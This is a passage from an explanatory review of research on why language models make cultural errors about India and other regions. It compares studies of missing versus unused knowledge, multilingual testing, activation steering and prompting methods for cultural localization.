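Bhagat and colleagues tested the second explanation on the errors that Indian readers had marked in generated stories. One story set in Manipur placed the statue of Paona Brajabashi at the Polo Ground, and the annotator commented that it stands at the Khongjom War Memorial. GPT-4.1 turned the passage and the comment into a question about where the statue is. Sixty-one people then checked the questions made this way, and corrected or removed those that were unclear, had several possible answers or did not involve culture. The resulting set, TALES-QA, has 1,683 questions, each in the language of its source story.

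The six models that had written the stories then answered the questions. For each model, the "own errors" columns cover only the questions made from errors in its own stories.

| Model | English, all questions | English, own errors | Indic languages, all questions | Indic languages, own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.3% | 78.0% | 74.1% | 72.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.2% | 86.7% | 66.1% | 67.2% |
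| GPT-4.1 | 79.4% | 75.7% | 62.1% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.2% | 71.2% | 57.6% | 63.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.0% | 74.1% | 58.1% | 61.7% |
| Aya 32B | 69.4% | 72.2% | 41.0% | 36.5% |
| Average | 76.9% | 76.3% | 59.8% | 59.6% |

Guessing explains little of this, because only 43% of the English questions and 28% of the Indic ones were multiple-choice or true-or-false. Nearly all the rest required a single word or short phrase. If every multiple-choice question had four options, blind guessing would score about 14% in English and 11% in the Indic languages. With two options, it would score 22% and 14%.

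Bhagat and colleagues conclude that a lack of knowledge cannot explain most of the errors. The best support for this is that, on average, models did almost as well on questions about their own errors as on questions about other models' errors. If the errors came from gaps in knowledge, each model should do worse on questions about its own. GPT-4.1 and Gemini did, but Llama and Gemma did better. The comparison is rough, because each model's errors produced a different set of questions and some sets may be harder.

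But answering a question correctly is easier than avoiding the same error in a story. One question asks which of three Odia dishes people don't typically serve at wedding feasts. The answer is pakhala (fermented rice). The question reveals that one of the dishes is out of place, but a model writing a wedding scene gets no such hint. Other questions don't test facts, such as one that asks which of two sentences about kolam, a South Indian floor drawing, contains a cliché. The checkers also removed questions without a clear answer, although many of the readers' complaints were matters of degree.

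A study of Igbo, a major language of Nigeria, shows that models can be much better at recognizing correct answers than explaining them. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash got 97.2% of the multiple-choice questions right, but only 26.0% of its explanations were fully correct. No other model exceeded 4.5%. "Fully correct" is a strict standard, and a partly correct explanation still shows some knowledge. But most models did no better when the prompts were entirely in English, so poor Igbo can't be the main reason for the low scores. The study concludes that the models have not learned Igbo culture in any language.

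Some gaps appear even in direct questions. *From Facts to Folklore* (2025) asked models about Bengali terms without context, and all of them did better on ordinary terms than on cultural ones, with food and religion the main exceptions. TALES-QA shows that models can answer many questions about facts they got wrong in stories, but a correct answer may reflect anything from firm knowledge to a weak association that a helpful question brings out.

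### Knowing the user's country and ignoring it

Miao and colleagues studied knowledge that models have but don't use. They chose facts so simple that nearly any model should have learned them, such as which currency a country uses. Their dataset, CAPRI, includes 3,672 conversations that end with a question about a temperature, distance, speed, room size or price in a picture. The users come from ten countries, including India.

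In one conversation, a customer gives a name and a phone number, then asks for the reading on a thermometer marked in both Fahrenheit and Celsius. A customer called James with an American number should get Fahrenheit, and one called Zhang Wei with a Chinese number should get Celsius. The researchers checked only the unit, so a model could misread the thermometer and still be marked correct.

Each model had to name the user's country and, as a separate task, answer the user's question. With one clue, the best model in each family named the right country about 80% of the time, and with two it was almost always right. The models used the right units in their answers much less often, even though the prompt told them to adapt the answer to the user's cultural background.

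The researchers then told the models to work out the user's background before answering. In the best model of each family that could reason step by step, the share of correct units rose to match or exceed the share of correct countries. Step-by-step reasoning without this instruction helped less. The instruction contained no information about any country, so the models must already have had the knowledge they needed.

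Small models benefited less. In Google's Gemma 4 family, only 3% of the smallest model's written reasoning explicitly used the user's country to choose a unit, compared with 93% for the largest. The program that counted these cases searched for words such as "so" and "therefore" and missed some reasoning that linked the country to the unit without them. Llama 3.2 11B often gave the wrong unit even when the user stated a country, so it may have lacked the facts or linked them too weakly to the country.

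Participants who had lived in a country for at least five years chose its units 91% of the time. When the user was American instead, participants from the other countries chose American units only 75% of the time, which suggests that people sometimes fall back on what they are used to, as models do.

### Defaults and word frequency

Miao and colleagues tested whether a model's defaults are simply the words it has seen most often. They removed every clue about the user and compared the models' answers with word counts in large web corpora. Most models refused to name a country, and those that named one usually chose the United States, yet the units they used were mostly metric.

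Word counts do not predict that preference. Metric units made up about 60% of the mentions for distance and temperature, about half for room size and only about 30% for speed. For prices, the counts did match the preference. "USD" appeared 113 million times, about twice as often as all the other tested currencies combined, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave every price in dollars when there were no clues.

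Word frequency may therefore explain why the models use dollars, but not why they use metric units. They may have learned that most countries use metric units, which makes those units a sensible default for an unknown user. Fine-tuning could also have taught the preference. The word counts can't distinguish between these explanations, and the corpora may differ from the models' own training text.

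CAPRI has limited relevance to the errors in Indian stories. The use of rupees is among the best-documented facts about India, so a model that ignores it is failing to use what it has learned. That failure doesn't show whether the model has learned what a Bodo child calls an elder.

Two other studies found similar lapses with less familiar facts:

- **Translation.** *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that chose the right meaning of a cultural item from a list but then mistranslated the item in a sentence. Several models did better when they first listed and explained the cultural items, then translated with those notes in front of them.
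- **Taboos.** In *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B could identify a taboo when asked about it. They still broke it when an English question raised the situation without mentioning the taboo.

As in CAPRI, the models that translated better wrote their own notes, so the improvement can't come from new information.

### Does it help to ask in the local language?

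The language of a question is a clue to the user's country. In a small follow-up, Miao and colleagues translated 63 conversations about prices into Korean, French and Portuguese. Qwen3-VL 32B then had little trouble identifying the country and gave far more prices in the local currency. But when language was the only clue, it still answered in dollars 29% of the time.

But models also understand most languages less well than English. A question in Telugu might bring out what a model learned from Telugu text, but the model might also misread the question. These effects push the score in opposite directions, so comparing scores in Telugu and English shows only the net result.

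Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *The Masked Advantage*. They tested about 80 models in 13 languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Telugu and Nepali, on two kinds of multiple-choice questions. Cultural questions, mostly from local exams, require knowledge of a particular place. Neutral questions cover general academic subjects. Every question was available in both English and the local language.

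The cultural and neutral questions may differ in difficulty, so the researchers did not compare percentages directly. They estimated a model's ability, θ, and each question's difficulty, *b*, on a common scale:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The researchers estimated a separate θ for each model, kind of question and language, then calculated three gaps:

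GlobalGap = θ(neutral, local language) − θ(neutral, English)

LocalGap = θ(cultural, local language) − θ(cultural, English)

KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

GlobalGap measures how much a model loses by working in the local language when no local knowledge is involved. Subtracting it from LocalGap is meant to leave only the advantage of reaching cultural knowledge through that language. These are the averages, grouped by how much digital text each language has:

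| Languages | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

For Telugu and Nepali, the calculation is −0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95. (Some of the other rows are off by 0.01 because of rounding.) If a model got 70% of each kind of question right in English, these gaps mean its accuracy in Telugu or Nepali would fall to about 41% on the neutral questions, but only to about 64% on the questions about local culture.

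KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of model-language combinations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often access cultural knowledge better in local languages, but that weak language skills hide this advantage.

For someone choosing which language to use, LocalGap matters more, because it includes the effect of weaker language skills. On average, models did slightly better on cultural questions in English in all three rows that contain Indian languages. But the strongest models in the study, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better in the local language in most cases. At the other extreme, the small model Tiny Aya did far better on questions about Assam in English than in Assamese.

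### What the subtraction assumes

Two especially important assumptions are that a question is equally difficult in both languages, and that weak language skills reduce a model's performance as much on cultural questions as on neutral ones.

The first assumption is doubtful because the two sets of questions were translated in opposite directions. Translators put the neutral questions, which came from an English test, into the local languages. Claude Sonnet 4 translated the cultural questions, which came from local sources, into English. If translation makes questions a little harder, it lowers the local-language score on neutral questions and the English score on cultural ones. Both changes increase KnowledgeGap, even if the model has no better access to knowledge through the local language.

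Native speakers checked the English versions of the cultural questions, and the researchers discarded the poor translations. But a correct translation can still be harder than the original, for example if a model knows a festival's name in Telugu script but not in Roman letters. Models may have seen the original questions in their pretraining data, which would also favor English on the neutral questions and the local language on the cultural ones.

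The second assumption could fail because the subjects differ. A physics question may depend on technical terms that rarely appear in Telugu text, while a question about a Telugu poet may depend on a name that appears often. A better comparison would take neutral and cultural questions from the same Telugu exams and translate both into English in the same way.

The Telugu result also depends on only 129 cultural questions, compared with 1,000 for Hindi. A large KnowledgeGap doesn't mean that a model knows a lot. A model could answer 20% of the questions correctly in English and 40% in Telugu, and still lack most of the facts.

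The study's results for five models adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic suggest that adaptation mainly improves language skills. All five had a smaller disadvantage on neutral questions than general models did in the same languages. KnowledgeGap was larger than average for the Greek and Polish models but slightly smaller for the Persian and Arabic ones. Two of the Indian regional models similarly improved in Hindi without seeming to learn more about India.

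### Stated and unstated context

Pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. GPT-4o answers "orange" when asked in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, but "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) measured how often seven models miss a local answer that they give when the country is named.

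Each question in their test has two possible answers, one local and one American. One question asks for the most common alcoholic drink "around here" and offers whiskey or rakı, a Turkish spirit. Another asks whether the user more likely lives in Chicago or Istanbul. The researchers asked the questions in English, starting with a statement such as "I live in Turkey", and again in Turkish without naming a country, then compared the model's scores. They did the same for Russian, French and Bengali.

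Stating the country usually raised the score by more than 10 percentage points. The gain was 35 points for Gemma 2 9B and 22 for the larger Gemma 2 27B. The largest gain was 68 points, for Aya 8B in Bengali.

This comparison changes both the language and the context, so part of Aya's gap may reflect poor Bengali. But the gap fell sharply when the researchers began the question with a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency. A word like that can't improve a model's Bengali, which suggests that missing context causes a large part of the gap.

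Some of the "wrong" answers are also defensible, because the language of a question narrows down where the user lives but doesn't determine it. GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities when no country was stated, and a person who writes in Turkish may well live in Berlin. The study treats Bengali as the language of Bangladesh, but people in Kolkata, India, also write in Bengali.

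### Steering a model from the inside

Veselovsky and colleagues also brought out local answers without stating the country in the prompt, by changing the model's internal calculations. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations, which later layers build on. The researchers recorded Gemma 2 9B's activations for questions with and without a stated country and took the difference:

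steering vector = average activations with the country − average activations without it

They then added the vector to the model's activations as it answered questions that named no country:

new activations = original activations + α × steering vector

The number α sets the strength of the change. Steering made the model choose the local answer more often, though not as often as stating the country did. A vector computed from questions about people's names also worked on questions about cities and customs, and one computed from English prompts worked in other languages.

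The vector from the questions about names contains no facts about drinks or festivals, so if adding it improves the answers on those subjects, the model must already have linked particular drinks and festivals to the country. But the test requires little knowledge, since a model only has to associate Turkey more strongly with rakı than with whiskey. It can do that without knowing when people drink rakı or what they eat with it.

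*Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (Khanuja, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for less familiar knowledge in open writing. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's activations into many features, some of which respond to recognizable subjects such as olives or tea. They identified the features that best distinguish one country from another, using 4,334 statements about 22 countries, including India. They then strengthened a country's features while the model wrote.

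Two language models served as judges, comparing the steered texts with texts from prompts that named the country but used no steering. For Gemma 2 9B, the judges rated the steered text more faithful to the culture in 48% of comparisons and less faithful in 24%. They rated its cultural content rarer in 53% and more common in 17%. Khanuja and colleagues conclude that models don't necessarily lack knowledge of rarer cultural content, though this varies by culture.

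Language models are weak judges of that claim. A dish can seem rare because few people know it or because the model invented it, and a judge model with the same gaps in its knowledge may miss the difference. The study would be more convincing if readers from each country had checked the rare items, as the annotators did for the Indian stories. *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also reports that changing a model's internal features can shift its cultural output without retraining.

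### Which errors are failures to use knowledge?

Unused knowledge best explains errors where a model gives a default answer even though the right one is well documented. Prices in dollars and orange pumpkins in Japan are clear examples. Presenting northern and central Indian customs as typical of the whole country is probably another, since models had almost as much knowledge of the other regions. Some unlikely scenes, such as pakhala at a wedding feast, may have the same cause. The model may have learned when people eat pakhala but not use that information when listing Odia dishes.

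Missing facts better explain the invented market in Guntur and the wrong names for Bodo elders. They could also explain why stories about small towns contain more cultural and factual errors.

Better instructions can't supply facts that a model lacks. In English, models failed about a quarter of the TALES-QA questions made from their own errors, which suggests that roughly a quarter of those errors involve missing facts. This estimate may be too low, because the questions contained hints, or too high, because some questions had more than one reasonable answer.

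The line between missing and unused knowledge isn't sharp. A model that has read about a festival twice may recognize its name in a list but never mention it in a story. More text about the festival could help as much as a better prompt. Such weak learning may be why OLMo-7B usually answered with chicken or rice even though it had learned more than a thousand specific dishes.

Many errors in Indian-language stories have a third cause, weak command of the language. A model that writes "Phuphaji" for an aunt may still have learned how Indian families are organized. The failure rate of about 40% on the Indic questions in TALES-QA includes both language errors and missing facts. Asking the same questions in English, as the Basque study did, would help separate the two.

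## How far does prompting correct the errors?

Rewording a prompt takes very little effort, so most users and companies try it first. Most studies of cultural prompting use survey questions about values, and only a few examine stories and essays.

### Moving a model across the values map

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), Tao, Viberg and colleagues tested five of OpenAI's GPT models. When the prompt named no country, all five gave answers close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. According to Rathore, giving the later models a national identity in the prompt brought their answers closer to the country's own for 71–81% of countries. A substantial gap remained, and the prompt could make the match worse for countries that a model already resembled.

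Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the test on five models that anyone can download. They calculate the distance between a model and a country in four steps:

1. The model answers the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map several times, with small changes to the description of the respondent, such as "average" or "typical" person.
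2. The researchers turn each answer into a number and express it as a distance from the average human answer, in standard deviations.
3. Using weights from the human survey, they combine the ten numbers into two coordinates, *x* for survival versus self-expression and *y* for traditional versus secular-rational values.
4. They average the coordinates over the different descriptions and measure the straight line to the country's position:

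d = √((x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²)

Suppose a country is at (−1, −0.5) and a model is at (2, 0.5). The distance between them is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2. If a prompt moves the model to (0.5, 0), the distance falls to about 1.6.

The table shows the average distance over all countries. In the middle column, the prompt began with a sentence such as "You are a citizen of India."

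| Model | No country named | Country named | Automatically optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Llama 4 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Naming the country cut the distance by 29% to 56%. The prompts for the last column came from DSPy, a program that searches for better wordings. One model proposes instructions, the model under test answers the ten questions with each one, and DSPy keeps the instruction that gives the smallest average distance. This beat the handwritten sentence for four of the five models. But when a very small model proposed the instructions, the search clearly beat the handwritten sentence only for Llama 4.

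Eren and colleagues scored the optimized prompts on countries the program had not used in its search, so the gains carry over to new countries. But they used the same ten questions throughout, so the program may have found wordings that help only with those questions. They also warn that a smaller distance on the map does not necessarily mean culturally appropriate writing.

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, used a different survey, which yields scores on Hofstede's six dimensions of values. They tested eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each model answered 24 questions 50 times for each of six countries, and the distance is the sum of the six differences in score:

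D = Σ |model's score − country's score|

Seven of the eight models moved closer to the six countries overall. The total distance fell by 22% for India, 19% for Japan, 17% for China and 13% for the United States, but it rose by about 4% for Iran and 14% for France. When the models answered as French people, all of them were closer to the United States than to France.

Llama 3.1 was the only model that moved away from most of the countries when prompted, doing so for five of the six. Without a prompt it had been unusually close to Iran, India and France, so this may be the backfiring that Tao and colleagues described.

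After the improvement, the models were still about 21 points from India on each dimension, on scales with a midpoint of 50. The exact distances are uncertain because they depend on the constants used to center each scale. Different constants would shift every model's scores and could change which countries each model appears to resemble.

### Why the results for India look weaker

Agarwal and colleagues also tried cultural prompting in their comparison of Indian and global models, telling each model that it was an average person in India. On the values map, this moved the global models about 20% closer to India but the Indian models only 6%. No model reached India's quarter of the map with any prompt. Asking the questions in Hindi moved the Indian models 18% closer, but mainly because it moved them towards the United States, which also brought them nearer to India.

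On the opinion questions, the prompt changed the models' lean between India and the United States by an average of 0.02 on a scale from −1 to +1. On CulturalBench, it narrowed the gap in scores between the American and Indian questions from 16.1 to 14.4 percentage points, but only because scores on the American questions fell more than those on the Indian ones.

These results are more consistent than they look. The 20% for global models is close to Luther and Brown's 22% for India, although the two surveys measure different things. Eren and colleagues' larger reductions are averages over many countries, some of which are very far from the models' default and so have more room for improvement. For example, with one optimized prompt, GPT-OSS 120B moved 4.3 units closer to Jordan but only 0.1 units closer to the United States.

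The measures also differ in what they can detect. Agarwal and colleagues' measure of opinion shows only which population a model leans towards, so it would not change if a prompt brought the model's answers closer to those of both populations. The unchanged result therefore shows that the prompt did not make models lean towards India, but their answers may still have moved somewhat closer to Indian opinion. The factual questions are a simpler case, since telling a model that it is Indian gives it no information about India.

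The weak response of the Indian models is harder to explain. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that regional training made them more rigid. The models may also just be worse at following instructions, as several had trouble with the question format.

### The wording matters, and so does overshooting

To bring in a country such as India, a prompt can tell the model to be a person from India, tell it that the user is Indian, or ask it to predict what Indians would say. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compared these three approaches on the World Values Survey. Asking for a prediction most consistently brought answers closer to those of real respondents, while the other two had weaker or less predictable effects. One possible reason is that asking for a prediction poses a factual question, while assigning a role encourages the model to play a character.

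Other recent studies also found that assigning a role is unreliable. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), British and South African roles tended to move models away from what people in those countries said. A minimal, direct prompt improved alignment by 11.7 points, so the format can matter as much as the country. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, roles changed the scores of the leading models it tested by at most 0.8 points. The largest gain for any model, 12.8 points, came from telling it to answer as a professor. That role contains no information about Igbo culture and probably just encouraged more careful answers.

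A model can also respond too strongly. In Luther and Brown's study, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 changed their answers most from one country to another, but neither was among the three models closest to the real scores. They seem to have exaggerated the differences between countries.

Prompting can also make models favour local items too readily. *CoCoA* (2026) tested cultural prompts on sentences with a missing word, which the model could fill with a local or a Western item. The prompts pushed models towards the local item even in sentences that gave no reason to prefer either. An Indian character can reasonably order a pizza, and a model that never allows this has replaced a Western default with a local one. The study also used a single "Indian" role for four Indian languages, which could hide regional differences.

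### An experiment with 115 Indian writers

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether a prompt improves the help that a model gives to someone writing about their own life. They recruited 115 Indians online. Each wrote four short pieces, about a favorite food, a favorite festival, a public figure they admired, and a request to their boss for time off. The researchers divided them into four groups:

- 24 people wrote without AI.
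- 36 received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.
- 29 received suggestions from Sarvam-M, the Indian model.
- 26 received suggestions from Sarvam-M with an added instruction that it was assisting an Indian user.

Participants could accept or reject each suggestion. Without the added instruction, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions for foods and public figures were not Indian. It proposed pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey, much as GPT-4o did. For festivals, it usually proposed Diwali, while GPT-4o proposed Christmas. When one participant began writing about India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue, which is how many Americans celebrate their own Independence Day.

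With the instruction, every first suggestion was Indian, but the descriptions hardly changed. Before the instruction, Sarvam-M's descriptions included a "comforting bowl of happiness" for food and phrases such as "naan bread", although naan is already a kind of bread. Afterwards they still included "spices that tell a story" and a "joyous time filled with lights and laughter", promotional phrases that would fit almost any country.

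The researchers also measured how similar each group's essays were to those by people who had written without AI, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning:

| Help with writing | Similarity to unaided Indian essays |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.559 |
| Sarvam-M | 0.575 |
| Sarvam-M, told that the user is Indian | 0.578 |

The instruction added 0.003, which is not statistically significant. For comparison, Rathore cites an earlier experiment in which AI suggestions raised the similarity between Indian and American essays from 0.48 to 0.54.

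The similarity scores are weaker evidence than the suggestions. Two people who write naturally about different foods will get a low score, and the comparison does not include how similar the unaided essays were to one another. A request for time off also gives little opportunity for cultural detail. But the suggestions show directly that the instruction changed the topic but not the style. The experiment did not test this instruction on GPT-4o, so its effect on a stronger model is unknown.

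### New names in the same story

Children's stories written by language models show the same split between details and everything else. Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, asked five models for stories on 125 topics, such as honesty and corruption, for children of 193 nationalities. They wanted to know whether a model changes the plot for each country or only the names and objects.

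The researchers first trained a program to guess the nationality from the story. It was almost always right for GPT-4o mini's stories. They then removed the words most closely associated with each nationality, a few at a time, until the program could do no better than chance. They had to remove 11% of the vocabulary for GPT-4o mini, and between 9% and 17% across the five models.

The remaining text was often the same across nationalities. Every nationality had stories with the phrase "there lived a young boy named", followed by Arjun for India and Timmy for the United States. The boy "loved to play" cricket in one story and baseball in another. After the removal, two GPT-4o mini stories for different countries shared 83% as many four-word phrases as two stories for the same country.

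This is good evidence that the wording is similar, but weaker evidence that the plots are. Any two stories shared only about 2% of their four-word phrases, so the models were not filling in a single template. The method may delete differences in plot along with the names. For example, if only Indian stories involve an arranged marriage, the method counts "arranged" as an Indian word and removes it. The prompts contained only a topic and a nationality, so a more detailed prompt might produce a more distinctive story.

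Rathore's small experiment with Indian storytelling traditions suggests that adding detail to a prompt may not be enough to correct the errors. Some prompts only named the tradition, while others added particulars, such as a Rajput hero who vows to protect cattle. The detailed prompts produced texts slightly more similar to the original Bengali tales (0.68 against 0.65) but less similar to the Tamil poems (0.58 against 0.65) and the Rajasthani epic (0.71 against 0.75). Each score is an average of only six texts, and a high score may partly reflect shared names such as Pabuji.

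### Asking for a different story

A prompt can also ask for variety without specifying what should vary. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 7,200 stories by GPT-4 Turbo about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. The study used three kinds of prompt. The plain prompt asked for one story without showing the model its earlier ones. The other two showed the model its earlier stories and asked for "another" story or "a different" one. Half of the requests also asked the model to mention the characters' caste where relevant.

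The researchers compared the characters with official population figures. The Indian government recognizes three broad groups of disadvantaged communities: Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes. Everyone else belongs to the "General" castes, which have traditionally had higher status. The table shows the General castes' share of the population and of the birth stories:

| State | Population | Plain prompt | "Another" story | "A different" story |
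|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan | 27% | 70% | 16% | 27% |
| Odisha | 15% | 50% | 11% | 27% |
| Tamil Nadu | 5% | 52% | 12% | 27% |
| Uttar Pradesh | 20% | 76% | 73% | 65% |

The effect of asking for "a different" story was hard to predict. The request produced exactly the right share in Rajasthan and hardly helped in Uttar Pradesh. But it did reduce the General castes' share of Uttar Pradesh's death stories from 77% to 23%.

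Prompting changed the characters' religion even less. About 19% of people in Uttar Pradesh are Muslim, but every wedding story set there with an identifiable religion was Hindu under every prompt. The exception was Odisha, where the model, when asked for different death stories, produced 97% that were neither Hindu nor Muslim. Most of these described "tribal" rituals without naming a tribe. Odisha's stories also had the most invented caste names, at 18%. Apparently, prompting could move the model away from its usual characters, but the model had too little information about the state's other communities to portray them specifically.

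Some of these swings may come from the study's design. Each new story followed the model's earlier ones, so one story about tribal rituals could influence the rest of the series. The researchers' statistical tests treat the stories as independent, which makes the exact percentages look more certain than they are.

Seth and colleagues argue that the model amplifies whatever is most common in its training data, so a modest majority in the data becomes nearly all of the output. If so, more varied training data might not be enough. Their explanation is plausible because text by and about Indian Muslims is not rare. But OpenAI has not published the training data, and the researchers could not measure it. Later training may also have narrowed the model's choices.

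Seth and colleagues acknowledge that a user can get a story about a Muslim wedding by asking for one, but they argue that users should not have to ask. They did not test whether the details of such a story would be accurate.

### Supplying the missing facts

A prompt can supply a fact that a model lacks, but the model must also be able to use it. Agarwal and colleagues tested models on NormAd's etiquette scenes about India. The global models did better when the prompt gave the relevant rule than when it only named the country. But two of the weakest Indian models, Airavata and Gajendra, stayed close to chance even with the rule.

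*Through the Prism of Culture* (Chhikara, Kumar and Chakraborty, 2025) used prompts closer to real requests. Its 12 scenarios concern local Indian customs that differ from the better-known national ones. In one, a man in a village in Uttar Pradesh wants to marry a woman of his own caste from the same village and asks whether anyone would object. Custom in parts of North India forbids marriage within the village, but all five models approved of the match.

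The researchers tried several ways of adding context. In one, the model first wrote down what it knew about the scenario. In another, the prompt included a hint that pointed to the tradition, such as a reminder to consider village marriage rules in North India. The table shows how many of the 12 explanations were correct:

| Model | Plain question | With the model's own notes | With a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
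| GPT-4o | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Rewording the scenario did not help any model. Translating it into the regional language usually made the results worse or left them unchanged. Hints raised the number of correct explanations from 18 to 40 out of 60, but most models still could not explain the village marriage rule.

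Some hints nearly give away the answer. In one scenario, the question is whether all Hindu communities worship many gods, and the hint is to consider groups like the Lingayats, who worship only Shiva. A user who knew enough to write that hint would have little need to ask the question. Chhikara and colleagues describe the hints as automatic, with a model first identifying the tradition and region. However, one hint names a ritual in which villagers marry two frogs to bring rain, and none of the models could name that ritual in the plain test. It is therefore unclear how many of these hints a model could produce on its own.

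The answer key is also open to question. It relies partly on old village studies because newer ones are scarce, and some of the customs may have changed since. With only 12 scenarios, one disputed answer can change a model's score by about eight percentage points.

### Looking up cultural knowledge automatically

A system can search a collection of cultural statements and add the most relevant ones to the prompt, so the user doesn't have to supply them. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) built such a collection for China, Indonesia, Japan, England and Egypt. They had GPT-4o write statements about everyday life in the form "if someone does this, they or others will then do that", and joined them into chains. Unlike a list of separate facts, a chain can describe the steps from a proposal to a wedding.

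Adding the statements made little difference on quizzes. Across 12 small models, scores changed by an average of 0.7 to 1.2 points on questions about Indonesia and by −1.5 to 0.4 points on questions about Arab countries. The statement nearest to a question may not contain the one correct answer, and the collection includes only Egypt among the 13 countries in the Arab quiz. Telling the models to reason step by step lowered their scores by about four points on both quizzes, perhaps because such small models reason badly.

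Stories improved more. Two people from each of three countries rated English stories from 1 to 10 for how accurately they reflected local customs and values. These are the averages for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters:

| Country | Plain prompt | With separate facts | With chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 6.6 | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| Indonesia | 7.0 | 6.9 | 7.7 |
| Egypt | 6.6 | 7.0 | 8.5 |

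Chains of events raised the average by 1.1 points, while separate facts raised it by only 0.2. This suggests that the order of events helps a model more than a list of details does, which matters for errors such as naming the wrong dish for a wedding. But the separate facts came from another project's collection, so the chains may have helped more because their material was better.

The raters also did not count errors, and a story with more local detail can seem more authentic even if some of that detail is wrong. Native speakers judged 81% of the English statements about Indonesia to be correct, and only 40% to be specific to the country. GPT-4o wrote all the statements, so the method can only give small models knowledge that the large model already has.

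India was not one of the five countries. No published study appears to have given a model reliable local facts and then asked Indian readers to mark the errors in its stories. The materials for such a study exist. The *TALES* annotators explained what was wrong in each passage they marked, and Sahoo and colleagues' list of cultural items covers every Indian state. Researchers could add notes from one group of readers to the prompt and have other readers from the same town judge the new stories.

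### Ranking the methods

The table ranks the methods by how well each corrects the kinds of error that Indian readers found. The ranking is a judgement, because no study has compared all the methods on the same task.

| Method | What it corrects | What it tends to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying local facts or rules | Missing facts, and customs in the wrong place or order | Failures to apply a fact, and anything the notes omit |
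| Telling the model to work out where the user lives before it answers | Wrong defaults for well-known facts, such as currency | Facts the model never learned |
| Naming the country or region | Foreign foods and festivals, and part of the gap in average survey answers | Stock phrases, familiar plots and regional errors |
| Optimizing the wording automatically | More of the gap in average survey answers | Unknown outside the survey |
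| Asking for variety | Some overrepresentation of dominant groups, unpredictably | Absent religions and invented details |

None of these studies appears to include the leading models of late 2026. The newest models in the survey tests date from 2025, and the experiments on Indian stories and essays used GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Sarvam-M, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. Newer models may write less formulaic prose and use supplied facts better. They may also overcorrect more, as GPT-5 did when its answers varied more between countries than the real differences justified.

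Supplying facts comes first, but someone must have recorded them. Notes on a wedding in Kolkata are easy to find. A developer looking for notes on a Bodo or Santali wedding would face the same shortage of text that probably caused the errors, and would have to ask people who have attended one.
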